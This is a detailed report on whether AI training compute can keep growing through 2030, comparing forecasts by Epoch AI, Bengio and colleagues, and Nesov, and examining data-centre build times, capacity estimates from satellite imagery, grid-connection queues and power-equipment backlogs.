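Given all the constraints, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, which is the size a run would reach if the trend continued. Power was the tightest limit, but Epoch AI thought it might be easier to expand than chipmaking. The energy industry is less concentrated, and even if developers had to pay for new power plants, power would cost about 40% as much as the chips.

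So far, the forecast has held up fairly well. Epoch AI assumed that chip performance would improve by 44% a year. If the number of chips produced also grew by 30–100% a year, the total computing power produced should grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. The computing power sold has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. The low end of the range for a single campus, 1 gigawatt by 2030, already looks too cautious, since the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene campus was due to be fully running by November 2026. Epoch AI also suggested that investors might be persuaded if a model like GPT-5 earned over $20 billion in its first year. Anthropic's annualised revenue alone passed that level in early 2026.

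### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts. They expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need 4–16 gigawatts. They judge that US power construction is probably enough for runs of around 10 gigawatts, so energy is unlikely to limit compute growth this decade. That conclusion fits the lower part of their range better, because a 16-gigawatt run would need about 60% more power than they expect to be available.

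The estimate for chips leaves more room for growth. Production trends would allow a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, while current growth requires only 10,000 times. This is weaker confirmation of Epoch AI's work than it seems, because the estimate partly reuses that work. For example, its figure for the share of the world's AI chips held by one company, 10–40%, matches Epoch AI's from 2024.

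The judgement also depends on continued investment. Bengio and colleagues say it is unknown whether investment will continue, and that this is a major reason why future AI capabilities are uncertain. They expect that companies may sharply cut spending on larger runs if the hundreds of billions of dollars now going into data centres fail to produce revenue.

### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

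Vladimir Nesov made money the main constraint in *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. He compared the systems that developers use for their largest runs:

| Year | Training system | Cost | Operations per second | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | not given | 7.2 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion | 10^20 | 3 × 10^26 |
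| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene | $22–28 billion | 1.1 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 (projected) | not specified | $140 billion | 1.5 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^28 |

From 2022 to 2028, the speed of these systems rises about 2,000-fold. Between 2024 and 2026, the cost of a system grew 2.35-fold a year, while computing power per dollar grew about 1.4-fold. Spending therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

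Nesov considered $140 billion for one system in 2028 borderline plausible. Two more years at the same pace would raise the cost to $770 billion, which he thought no company could pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. If budgets stop rising at that point, compute grows only through the 1.4-fold annual improvement in value for money. Another 2,000-fold increase would then take about 22 years (log 2,000 ÷ log 1.4), until around 2050.

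One of two objections from commenters was that chip designers, mainly Nvidia, would have to cut their profit margins if spending levelled off, so compute would get cheaper faster. Nesov replied that margins make up at most about 60% of a system's cost. Removing them entirely would give a one-time saving of a little under three of the 22 years.

Another commenter estimated growth from the supply side. If factories increased chip production 1.3-fold a year and each chip improved 1.2-fold, compute would grow about 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, which is less than half the current one, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years.

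Nesov then moved his own date to about 2045 for a different reason. He had assumed flat budgets, but large companies grow. The biggest investment projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the largest technology companies could each spend around $80 billion a year. Similar growth in spending after 2028 would raise training compute about 1.1-fold a year, on top of the 1.4-fold a year from cheaper compute. However, he expected a painful fall in investment in the early 2030s, followed by a recovery from a lower level.

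He has also since pushed back his timetable, expecting training systems to reach only 2 gigawatts in 2028, rather than the 5 gigawatts the earlier trend would require, and 5 gigawatts by about 2030. In 2026 he estimated that the largest runs would use 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP that year, 2 × 10^28 in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031. These estimates imply that growth in training compute slows from 3.9-fold a year between 2026 and 2028 to 2.2-fold a year between 2028 and 2031.

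The 2028 figure is less than half Nesov's original one. The 2031 figure is higher than his original post implies, since 5 × 10^28 in 2028, growing 1.4-fold a year, gives only 1.4 × 10^29 by 2031. It is about the size of run that Epoch AI thought feasible in 2030. His forecast and Epoch's therefore differ much less for this decade than a slowdown lasting until 2050 would suggest. The long slowdown depends on AI failing to earn enough to justify larger budgets, which Nesov said he didn't particularly expect but couldn't rule out.

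### Why runs will not keep getting longer

Longer training runs need fewer chips and less power for the same compute. Epoch AI found that run length grew 1.4-fold a year across 38 large language models, but this growth is unlikely to last. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains the economic reason.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants a finished model by time T. If it buys chips and starts training at time S, it can train for T − S, but with the chips and methods available at S. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful training it gets is proportional to

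e^(g × S) × (T − S)

Starting slightly later raises the first factor at a rate of g a year, because the developer gets better chips and methods. It lowers the second at a rate of 1/(T − S), because less time remains. The two effects balance when

T − S = 1/g

If a run lasts longer than this, a competitor with the same budget can start later, finish on the same day and end up with a better model.

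Epoch AI currently uses growth rates of 3x a year for algorithmic progress and 1.35x a year for computing per dollar. These give g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. The 2022 version gave 1.2 years because it used a slower rate of algorithmic progress, measured on image recognition.

The same formula shows how much a developer loses by choosing another length:

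| Length of run | Useful training, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

The nine-month limit is soft. A developer short of chips could train for a year and lose little, but training for two years would waste more than half of the possible benefit. Faster progress in algorithms shortens the best training run. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be under six months, and developers would have reason to use less training compute on the same cluster.

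But developers don't seem to choose run lengths this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* (2023) tested the model on 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, which is consistent with a limit of about nine, but on average the runs used chips 2.5 years out of date. Under the model, shorter runs should also have used better-value hardware than longer runs from the same year, and in almost every year they didn't. New chips arrive every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months often gains nothing. The post also reports that researchers associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said they didn't plan around future hardware.

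According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, training runs rarely exceed six months in practice because no developer wants to release a model that is already outdated. This simpler reason may be enough to keep runs short.

On current trends, training runs will reach the calculated limit on their length in May 2027. The estimate of 6 gigawatts for a 2030 run still holds, since it assumes about seven months of training. Fitting the same run onto a single 5-gigawatt campus is harder, because Epoch AI's calculation for that case assumed more than 300 days. Once runs stop getting longer, developers could partly compensate by spreading each run across more clusters.

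### From possible supply to finished clusters

Estimates of supply are most useful for showing what cannot happen. Elevenfold growth had to end, whatever developers wanted, because it would soon have cost more than the US could pay. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 faces no comparable limit, but someone still has to pay for the cluster, which Epoch AI estimated would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI deliberately left open whether anyone would pay for it.

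Developers also have to order power and chips in time. Epoch AI estimated that a large expansion of gas or solar power takes three to five years from the decision to build, and Bengio and colleagues give the same range for a chip factory. A run in 2030 therefore depends on commitments made between about 2025 and 2027. Transmission lines typically take about ten years, so any new line needed for the run should have been under way by 2020. If investors wait to see what one cluster earns before ordering the next, as the lead-time argument assumes, developers could lack the capacity for a 2030 run even though suppliers could have met the demand.

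The power estimate could also be too low. Epoch AI based it on growth forecasts from utilities and independent analysts, and assumed that supply would not exceed them. Those forecasts partly reflect expected demand from data centres. If developers order more power than forecast, and order it early enough, power companies could build more capacity than Epoch AI assumed.

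## How long large AI data centres take to build

If lead times grow with scale, the largest data centres should take longer to build than smaller ones. Companies have finished enough of the largest ones since 2024 to start testing this. The most detailed public record is Epoch AI's database of AI data centres, which Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 to cover 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval: 30% to 79%).

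### Dating a building from satellite images

Companies rarely announce exactly when a building starts running, so Epoch AI estimates the dates from satellite images, permits and company statements. It looks for three milestones at each campus. It counts construction as started when images or permits show land clearing or building work. It counts the campus as first operating when the site shows signs of drawing power, or when a finished building has its cooling and power equipment. The third milestone is when the campus as a whole could draw 1 gigawatt, even if more buildings are still going up.

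Satellite images can show a data centre's roof but not the chips beneath it, so Epoch AI assumes by default that operation starts 150 days after the roof is finished. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence of both before treating the data centre as operational.

A building can look finished well before it is running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's American sites published on 17 April, put Abilene's working capacity at 0.6 gigawatts because four of its buildings looked complete. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 megawatts of computing equipment was operational, about what two buildings use. Epoch AI halved its figure and, according to its *Changelog*, moved the start dates of the third and fourth buildings from 1 April to late May and those of the last two from July to November.

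Power is harder to estimate than dates. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building gives a rough measure of the power inside. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and estimates how much heat each can remove from the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

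IT power is the power available to chips, servers and other computing equipment. Total power also includes cooling and lighting. Epoch AI assumes by default that total power is 1.2 times IT power at hyperscalers' sites and 1.4 times elsewhere. The figure in a "gigawatt campus" announcement is sometimes total power, and it is often planned capacity rather than capacity already running.

In principle, the cooling estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, because how much heat a unit removes depends on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, such as one based on a chip count, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true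 value. Power at the largest sites has been growing 2.3-fold a year, so an error of a factor of 1.4 equals about five months of growth.

### From cleared ground to a gigawatt

The fastest large build was Colossus 1 in Memphis, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) finished in 122 days. The company converted a disused appliance factory, so it didn't have to put up a building, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. BOND, an investment firm, dates the first computing job to 30 August 2024, so work began around the end of April. The site then had about 100,000 H100s and 139 megawatts of IT power, far short of a gigawatt.

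Colossus 2 also began with an existing building, a Memphis warehouse that xAI bought in March 2025, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates land clearing next to the warehouse to the end of February. The site had 239 megawatts of IT power by October 2025, 490 by April 2026 and 946 by mid-June, fifteen and a half months after work began. With cooling and other overheads, its total power in June was well above 1 gigawatt. To get power quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi.

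Abilene's estimated build time is longer, at 29 months from land clearing until all eight buildings are running. On 10 September 2026 Oracle said that it had delivered six of them, with 618 megawatts of IT power. The November date for the last two is less certain. Epoch AI noticed that Building 8 looked in March 2026 much as Building 3 had the previous September, and assumed that it would also take seven months to start running. Epoch AI has since moved Building 3's start from April to late May, which would put Building 8's start in late November.

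The campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 398 megawatts of IT power in June 2025, 910 in March 2026 and 1,037 in October 2026. Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio had 76 megawatts by October 2025 and 676 by late November 2026.

Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less. Colossus 2 has since reached that scale months before the two-year mark, but Abilene probably took about two years and five months to pass 1 gigawatt.

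The same month, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast when five sites would reach 1 gigawatt of total power. Epoch AI's later estimates can be used to check these forecasts. With the default overheads, 1 gigawatt of total power means about 830 megawatts of IT power at the Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites, and about 710 megawatts at the other two.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 gigawatt | Date on later estimates | IT power, end of November 2026 |
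|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | by March 2026 | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | between April and June 2026 | 1,246 MW |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | not yet | 636 MW |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | not yet | 676 MW |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 824 MW |

Three of the five sites reached their expected capacity roughly two to four months late, a short delay for projects of this size. The other two had not reached it, but they may be smaller than Epoch AI had thought, rather than late. In April 2026, for example, Epoch AI removed six buildings from its estimate for Prometheus after an industry expert explained that they were not part of the AI cluster. By the end of November, the five sites together had about 5.7 gigawatts of total power, because Colossus 2 had grown well beyond 1 gigawatt.

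### Before the ground is cleared

These build times leave out the steps before land clearing, which can add years. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that it can take more than four years to get from land purchase to delivery. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of the data centre industry. They also report that hyperscalers keep a stock of land in several places and order the electrical equipment that takes longest to arrive while still planning a site.

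The database also leaves out projects that never start, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has begun and the site has a significant chance of being finished. A project abandoned after three years of seeking a permit doesn't count towards the build times. The finding of two years or less therefore applies only to projects that have already got through the most uncertain stage.

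How much this matters to the lead-time argument depends on when investors have to commit most of their money. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, servers and networks make up about two-thirds of a site's cost, and the owner can install them near the end. A company can therefore spend years preparing land and permits for a fraction of the total cost, then decide later whether to buy the servers and networks. If it already has prepared land, the wait after that decision may be close to Epoch AI's construction times, but a company starting with nothing must also wait for land and permits.

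### A record that doubled every seven months

Colossus 1 became the largest AI data centre in September 2024, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the record sizes from August 2024 to May 2026 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, which means doubling every seven months. When it randomly varied the sizes and dates to reflect their uncertainty, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

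The table compares the records with that line, which starts at 93,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. The later rows come from Epoch AI's updates and projections.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 170,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 260,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 380,000 |
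| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 480,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 640,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | 790,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 840,000 |
| End of November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| February 2027 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1.8 million | 1.9 million |
| October 2027 (projected) | Google's Goodnight | 2.0 million | 4.0 million |
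| November 2027 (projected) | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | 4.6 million |
| January 2028 (projected) | Meta's Hyperion | 4.1 million | 5.3 million |

Prometheus's May 2026 record is doubtful. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data centers* ranked it behind a site with 637,000 H100-equivalents, then days later raised its figure for Prometheus to 770,000. If Prometheus had only 770,000 in November, it probably had fewer than 760,000 in May. New Carlisle may then have held the record until Colossus 2 passed it. That would barely change the trend, since Prometheus and New Carlisle were close in size.

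Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity, mainly because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power* finds that the record for IT power at one site grew 2.3-fold a year from mid-2024 (90% interval 1.9 to 2.7), doubling every ten months.

### The gap expected in 2027

In June 2026 Epoch AI predicted a pause in the growth of the largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 was about to take the record with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and no site looked likely to be much larger until the second half of 2027. At the usual rate of growth, the record would more than quadruple in fifteen months.

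By the end of November, the gap had not appeared. Colossus 2 had grown by a third since June, to 1.475 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly on the trend line. Epoch AI's June projections for the site had stopped at 1.1 million, but xAI was already constructing a third building there. Epoch AI expects that building to bring the site to 1.8 million by February 2027, which would be within 6% of the trend.

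The gap has therefore moved to between February and October 2027, when, on current plans, the record will hardly rise while the trend line doubles. The gap may last longer, because some of the sites that should end it are running late. Between June and September 2026, Epoch AI pushed back its dates for the first two stages of Google's Goodnight campus in Texas by six months. QTS Cedar Rapids was due to have 990,000 H100-equivalents in mid-November 2026, enough to make it the third-largest site in the world, but at the end of that month it was not among the top five. Either the builders were late or Epoch AI had lowered its estimate.

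This looks more like a pause in the growth of computing capacity than a lasting slowdown. If Hyperion opens in January 2028 with 4.1 million H100-equivalents, it will have 78% of the capacity the trend predicts, which puts it about two and a half months behind. Capacity would then have grown an average of 3.1-fold a year from Colossus 1 to Hyperion, compared with 3.3-fold in the fitted trend.

Measured by power, the plans look more like a slowdown. The sites planned for 2028 have only about half the IT power expected from the trend. Epoch AI fitted a line that could bend once, using the past records and the planned sites. The line bent where the plans begin, and growth fell from 2.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence at most, because it rests on six past records and five plans. It also simulated the measurement error, and at the slower past growth rates from those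 simulations, all five planned sites would be on trend.

Better chips account for the difference. Epoch AI projects that Hyperion will have 2.1 times as much computing power per megawatt as Colossus 2 had in November 2026. With Colossus 2's chips, Hyperion would have only about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, barely more than Colossus 2 should have almost a year earlier. The return to trend therefore depends on chipmakers delivering enough next-generation chips in time. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for one planned site from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents when it assumed fewer of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips and more of the current ones (Epoch AI, *AI data centers updates*).

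Unexpected sites could still fill the gap. xAI built a site with 100,000 chips in four months, but a site with 2 million chips that nobody has started yet would have to go up much faster than any so far to be ready by autumn 2027. Epoch AI reviewed every known site that could plausibly set a record and concluded that the record is unlikely to grow faster than the trend through 2028. A gap in site size also doesn't necessarily hold back training runs, since a developer can link several campuses.

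### Hyperion as a test

In September 2025, Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to take four to five years to build, with completion in 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* dates land clearing to December 2024 and gives January 2028, about three years later, as the expected opening of the first phase.

The two dates are for different stages of Hyperion. One is for the complete site, which Meta says will have 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's is for a first phase with 1.6 gigawatts of IT power, and it has found no concrete evidence of 5 gigawatts at that site alone. The full site could still be completed in 2029 or 2030, or later. But the first phase would be nearly three times as large as any site in operation at the end of November 2026, and Meta can train models on it without waiting for the rest. The three-year figure is therefore more relevant to a developer that wants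 to know how soon it can use a much larger cluster.

Hyperion's start date remains a forecast, based largely on a date in a Meta blog post. The time needed to put up walls and a roof doesn't explain the delay. Two buildings had finished roofs by April 2026, 16 months after land clearing, and Epoch AI usually allows 150 days from a finished roof to operation, which would have had them running by September. Epoch AI expected the data centre to still be idle in December 2026, when the grid operator's new power stations were due to enter service.

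A rough comparison of two pairs of sites suggests that larger sites take longer to build, even when timed from the same stage. xAI started both Colossus sites with an existing building. The second reached 11 times the computing capacity of the first and took eleven and a half months longer, or 11 months per tenfold increase in capacity. Abilene and Hyperion both started with land clearing. Hyperion's first phase should have four times Abilene's capacity and take about seven months longer, or 12 months per tenfold increase.

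Both results are close to Edelman and Ho's rule of about a year per tenfold increase, though with only four sites this could easily be luck. Newer chips also make the later sites look larger. If size is measured by IT power instead, each tenfold increase adds 14 months for the first pair and 25 for the second. On this evidence, lead times seem to grow with scale, possibly faster than the rule predicts.

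However, companies can start using part of a site before the rest is finished. Colossus 2 had almost three times the capacity of Colossus 1 less than eight months after work began. Meta also began clearing land for Hyperion ten months before Prometheus, its earlier site, had any AI capacity. Clearing land is a small part of the cost, so Meta could still have cut back later. But its order of work is closer to that of a developer that orders ahead than one that waits for results before ordering more, and growth keeps slowing only if developers wait.

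### How much capacity is late

In spring 2026 many news outlets reported that half of the American data centre capacity due that year would be late or cancelled. The numbers came from Sightline Climate, a research company that tracks energy and infrastructure projects. It expected 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 to be late. By its count, developers had delayed 26% of the capacity due in 2025 and revised the date for another 10%. It found that only about 5 of the roughly 12 gigawatts due in 2026 were under construction.

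Knuhtsen and colleagues object mainly to what Sightline counts. They believe it tracks large, publicly announced projects, many by inexperienced developers, and so misses much of what is being built. They estimate from satellite images that the two largest hyperscalers alone have more than 5 gigawatts under construction. They also say the missing capacity consists almost entirely of projects that were never likely to open in 2026. They had already expected such projects to open in 2028 or later.

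One of their examples is Data City, a 5-gigawatt campus in Texas whose developer promised 300 megawatts in 2026. They found no sign of construction, and the company's website had little on it besides a contact button. Another Texas developer, Cloudburst, announced 1.2 gigawatts but promised only 50 megawatts by late 2026. Some public estimates still included the full 1.2 gigawatts for that year. If none of it were built by then, a tracker that counted the full amount as due would report 24 times as much delayed capacity as the developer had promised to deliver.

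When forecasting data centre capacity, SemiAnalysis gives more weight to projects that have land, a source of power and permits. Its model covers about 5,000 facilities, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026). Over the six months to June 2026, its forecast of the capacity that hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of the year changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for capacity that other companies build and rent out changed by less than 5%.

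These figures show that SemiAnalysis has been consistent, but not that it was right. Knuhtsen and colleagues also say they correctly predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts active by the end of 2026, but in June that was still only CoreWeave's target. And SemiAnalysis sells the model it is defending. Its criticism of the headlines is still convincing, because a project with no land or customer provides little evidence about how long construction takes.

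The two accounts are mostly compatible, because half of all announced capacity could miss its date while nearly all the capacity that hyperscalers have under construction arrives on time. Uptime Institute is even more sceptical of announcements than Sightline. Its *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts, and that half of those will reach their planned power, so only 25% of the planned power will ever be in use. The 25% figure is probably too low, because the calculation counts a site that reaches most of its planned power as supplying none.

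Projects well under way slip too, mostly by months. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a campus for the cloud company Nebius in four months. Late equipment and slow installation stretched this to 10 or 11 months, a pace Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast. Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner, had promised CoreWeave 250 megawatts by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Core Scientific's main expansion site, in Denton, Texas, had 67 megawatts by then and reached 262 in July 2026.

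In 2026, all five sites that Epoch AI expected to pass 1 gigawatt missed their dates. A tracker that counts any missed date would count them all as late, but all five were running, and three had passed 1 gigawatt by about the end of November. Delays of two to four months on a build of one to two and a half years slightly reduce growth in the year they occur, but they slow it permanently only if they keep getting longer.

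### Dropped plans and local opposition

A cancelled plan doesn't always mean less capacity. OpenAI and Oracle had intended to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the plan in early 2026, and OpenAI said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then agreed to take the neighbouring 900-megawatt site from the same builder, Crusoe. According to Epoch AI's June data, that site is due to open in stages from September 2027 and reach 1.5 million H100-equivalents by that November. The cancellation therefore matters more for OpenAI's compute than for the world's.

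Opposition from residents has caused longer delays. The clearest case is Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle plans to use for OpenAI. Its developers wanted to power it from two on-site gas plants, each sized to stay just under the pollution limit above which a stricter permit is required. The state regulator found that both could exceed the limit. After receiving about 7,155 public comments, it postponed its decision and ordered a hearing. Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells, but these still need a new gas pipeline. In March 2026 the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route.

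Forecasts for the campus now differ by about two years. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it expected to deliver capacity in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects completion in 2028. Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect the first power until 2029.

Few large AI data centre projects face bans or strong local opposition. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed suspending data centre construction, and at least four counties in Indiana had suspended it. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no existing data centres in those counties and only early-stage plans. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, in a state with less than 5 megawatts of data centre capacity planned. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres, but OpenAI's site there will probably have no more than 0.3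 gigawatts anyway. In Michigan, residents oppose a 1.4-gigawatt campus that OpenAI plans to use, but foundation work there had begun by March 2026.

Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that opposition rarely stops a large project that is already funded, but adds months to permits and hearings. In New Mexico it may have added years. Even if the New Mexico site were delayed until 2029, the record for the largest site would not change, because Epoch AI expects both New Carlisle and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to be larger by mid-2028. Fairwater's expected completion date has slipped from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028 since Epoch AI's first forecast.

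## Waiting times for grid connections and power equipment

Developers can build a data centre in about 18 months, but the grid works and equipment needed to power it can take three to five years. A finished data centre can therefore stand idle for lack of power, as Epoch AI expected to happen at Hyperion. How much this slows the growth of compute depends mainly on how early developers start arranging the grid works and equipment.

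### From a request to a live connection

To get grid power, a developer asks the local utility or grid operator for a certain number of megawatts by a certain date. Engineers simulate the grid with the new load to see which lines and substations it would overload, and the utility builds the necessary upgrades. At the site, crews build a substation. Its transformers lower the voltage from the level used on long-distance lines, and its switchgear (switches and circuit breakers) can cut off a faulty section. The grid operator then checks the installation and lets the site draw power.

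Requesting a grid connection costs little, so developers ask for far more power than they will use. ERCOT (2026) counted more than 438 gigawatts of requests from large users in Texas in mid-2026, nearly 90% of them for data centres. Demand on the Texas grid has never exceeded 85.5 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, AI data centres across the United States will need only 20–30 gigawatts by late 2027.

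Most of the Texas requests are at a very early stage. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives ERCOT's breakdown for April 2026:

| Stage | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| No study submitted | 321 |
| Study under review | 93.7 |
| Study requirements met | 22 |
| Approved to energise, not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Energised | 5.9 |

The size of a queue is therefore a poor guide to how long a serious project will wait. That size also depends on what the utility counts. *Speed to Power* (Frick, 2026) reports that Oncor, a Texas utility, has more than 180 gigawatts of demand from large customers in its queue, while Georgia Power has just over 15 gigawatts from large customers who have committed to taking service.

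Speculative requests do slow down the studies, though. ERCOT used to study each site separately, in order of arrival. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that ERCOT had designed this process for 40 to 50 projects and then received 225 new requests. ERCOT now studies projects in batches. Projects in the first batch had to meet deadlines in July 2026. Their results are due on 9 April 2027, according to ERCOT's board papers, as quoted in LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process* (2026). ERCOT will then tell each developer how many megawatts it can have and what it must pay (ERCOT, 2026). Projects that missed the deadlines wait for the next batch, which may start in June 2027. Enverus, an energy data company, expects the first batch to include 55 projects totalling 21.7 gigawatts, or about 5% of the queue.

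PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, is slower. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered PJM and five other regional operators to defend or change their rules for large users. PJM replied in November with a plan to study data centres and new power plants together in one 12-month process. It described this as twice as fast as its current process, which implies that the current one takes about two years. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM expects to take the first applications in late November 2027, so developers would get the first results around the end of 2028.

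The upgrades can take much longer than the study, because a new transmission line takes about ten years. A smaller site may not need one. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that a 100-megawatt data centre can use spare capacity on the local grid, but no local grid has a spare gigawatt. This is one reason lead times grow with the size of a site.

Grid operators increasingly want developers to pay for the upgrades. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, proposes that its other customers together pay at most $25 million per large connection, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). If a gigawatt site needed $500 million of upgrades, the developer would owe $475 million. That is a little over 1% of the $38 billion that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs by Epoch AI's rule of thumb,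 so delay is usually a bigger problem for developers than the cost of upgrades.

A connected site also needs enough power stations on the grid, and PJM is running short of them. In July 2026 it held an auction to secure generating capacity for 2028–29 and fell 6.8 gigawatts short of what it needed. PJM wants to fill the gap with contracts of up to 15 years, but the new capacity need not be in service until 2032–33. FERC has suspended the plan until the end of February 2027, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). New power stations also have to queue for a connection. Their queue peaked at nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023, and developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts of requests in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association.

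The final checks are also becoming stricter. Large computing sites have unexpectedly disconnected from the eastern and Texas grids, leaving those grids with more supply than demand. In May 2026 NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, responded with an alert listing seven essential actions on how grid companies model, study and commission these sites. NERC had issued only two alerts of that severity in its 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The extra testing will probably lengthen the wait, but by much less than a new line or transformer does.

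### Transformers and switchgear

The most commonly quoted waiting time is for high-power transformers. Zhou, summarising a Bloomberg report for the Hong Kong newspaper *The Standard*, gives delivery times of 24 to 30 months before 2020 and up to five years now. The data come from Sightline Climate, which also produced the disputed estimates of late data centres.

These figures cover only delivery, not the grid study before it or the installation after it. They also compare the usual range before 2020 with the longest waits today. Some buyers now wait twice as long as buyers used to, but the typical wait may have risen much less.

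Companies now build AI data centres in 18 months or less, which is shorter than even the old delivery time. The wait used to matter less because developers could often find a site that already had power equipment. Google put its first data centre across from a former aluminium plant, and hyperscalers have reused equipment from old steel mills and car factories. That equipment is too small for gigawatt sites.

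American buyers imported fewer than 1,500 high-power transformers from China in 2022 and more than 8,000 in 2025, so supply can grow quickly when buyers can import. A trade dispute could cut off that source. Zhou also reports shortages of switchgear and batteries.

### Generating power on site

A developer that can't wait for the grid can generate its own power, either permanently or until the connection is ready. Abilene's builders planned to start on gas turbines and add grid power later. Enverus has identified 23 projects in Texas, totalling about 12 gigawatts, that have bypassed ERCOT's queue by planning their own generation. In a Bloom Energy survey summarised by Energy Central (2026), utilities estimated that they were about two years behind the delivery dates hyperscalers expect, and nearly a third of developers planned to run entire campuses on on-site power by 2030. Bloom makes fuel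 cells for on-site power, so it benefits from these findings.

Gas turbines now also have a long queue. GE Vernova's orders and reservations for future production slots rose from 62 gigawatts in September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) to 122 gigawatts a year later (Zonebourse, *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street*, 2026). The company can make about 20 gigawatts a year, so filling them would take about six years.

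Dividing the backlog by annual production overstates the wait, because some customers order far in advance and the factories are expanding. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 gigawatts in August 2026 and expected to deliver 15 to 16 gigawatts during the year, which suggests a wait of four and a half years. But *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) puts the company's actual wait at about three years. Mitsubishi, the third large maker, had a backlog of 32 to 35 gigawatts.

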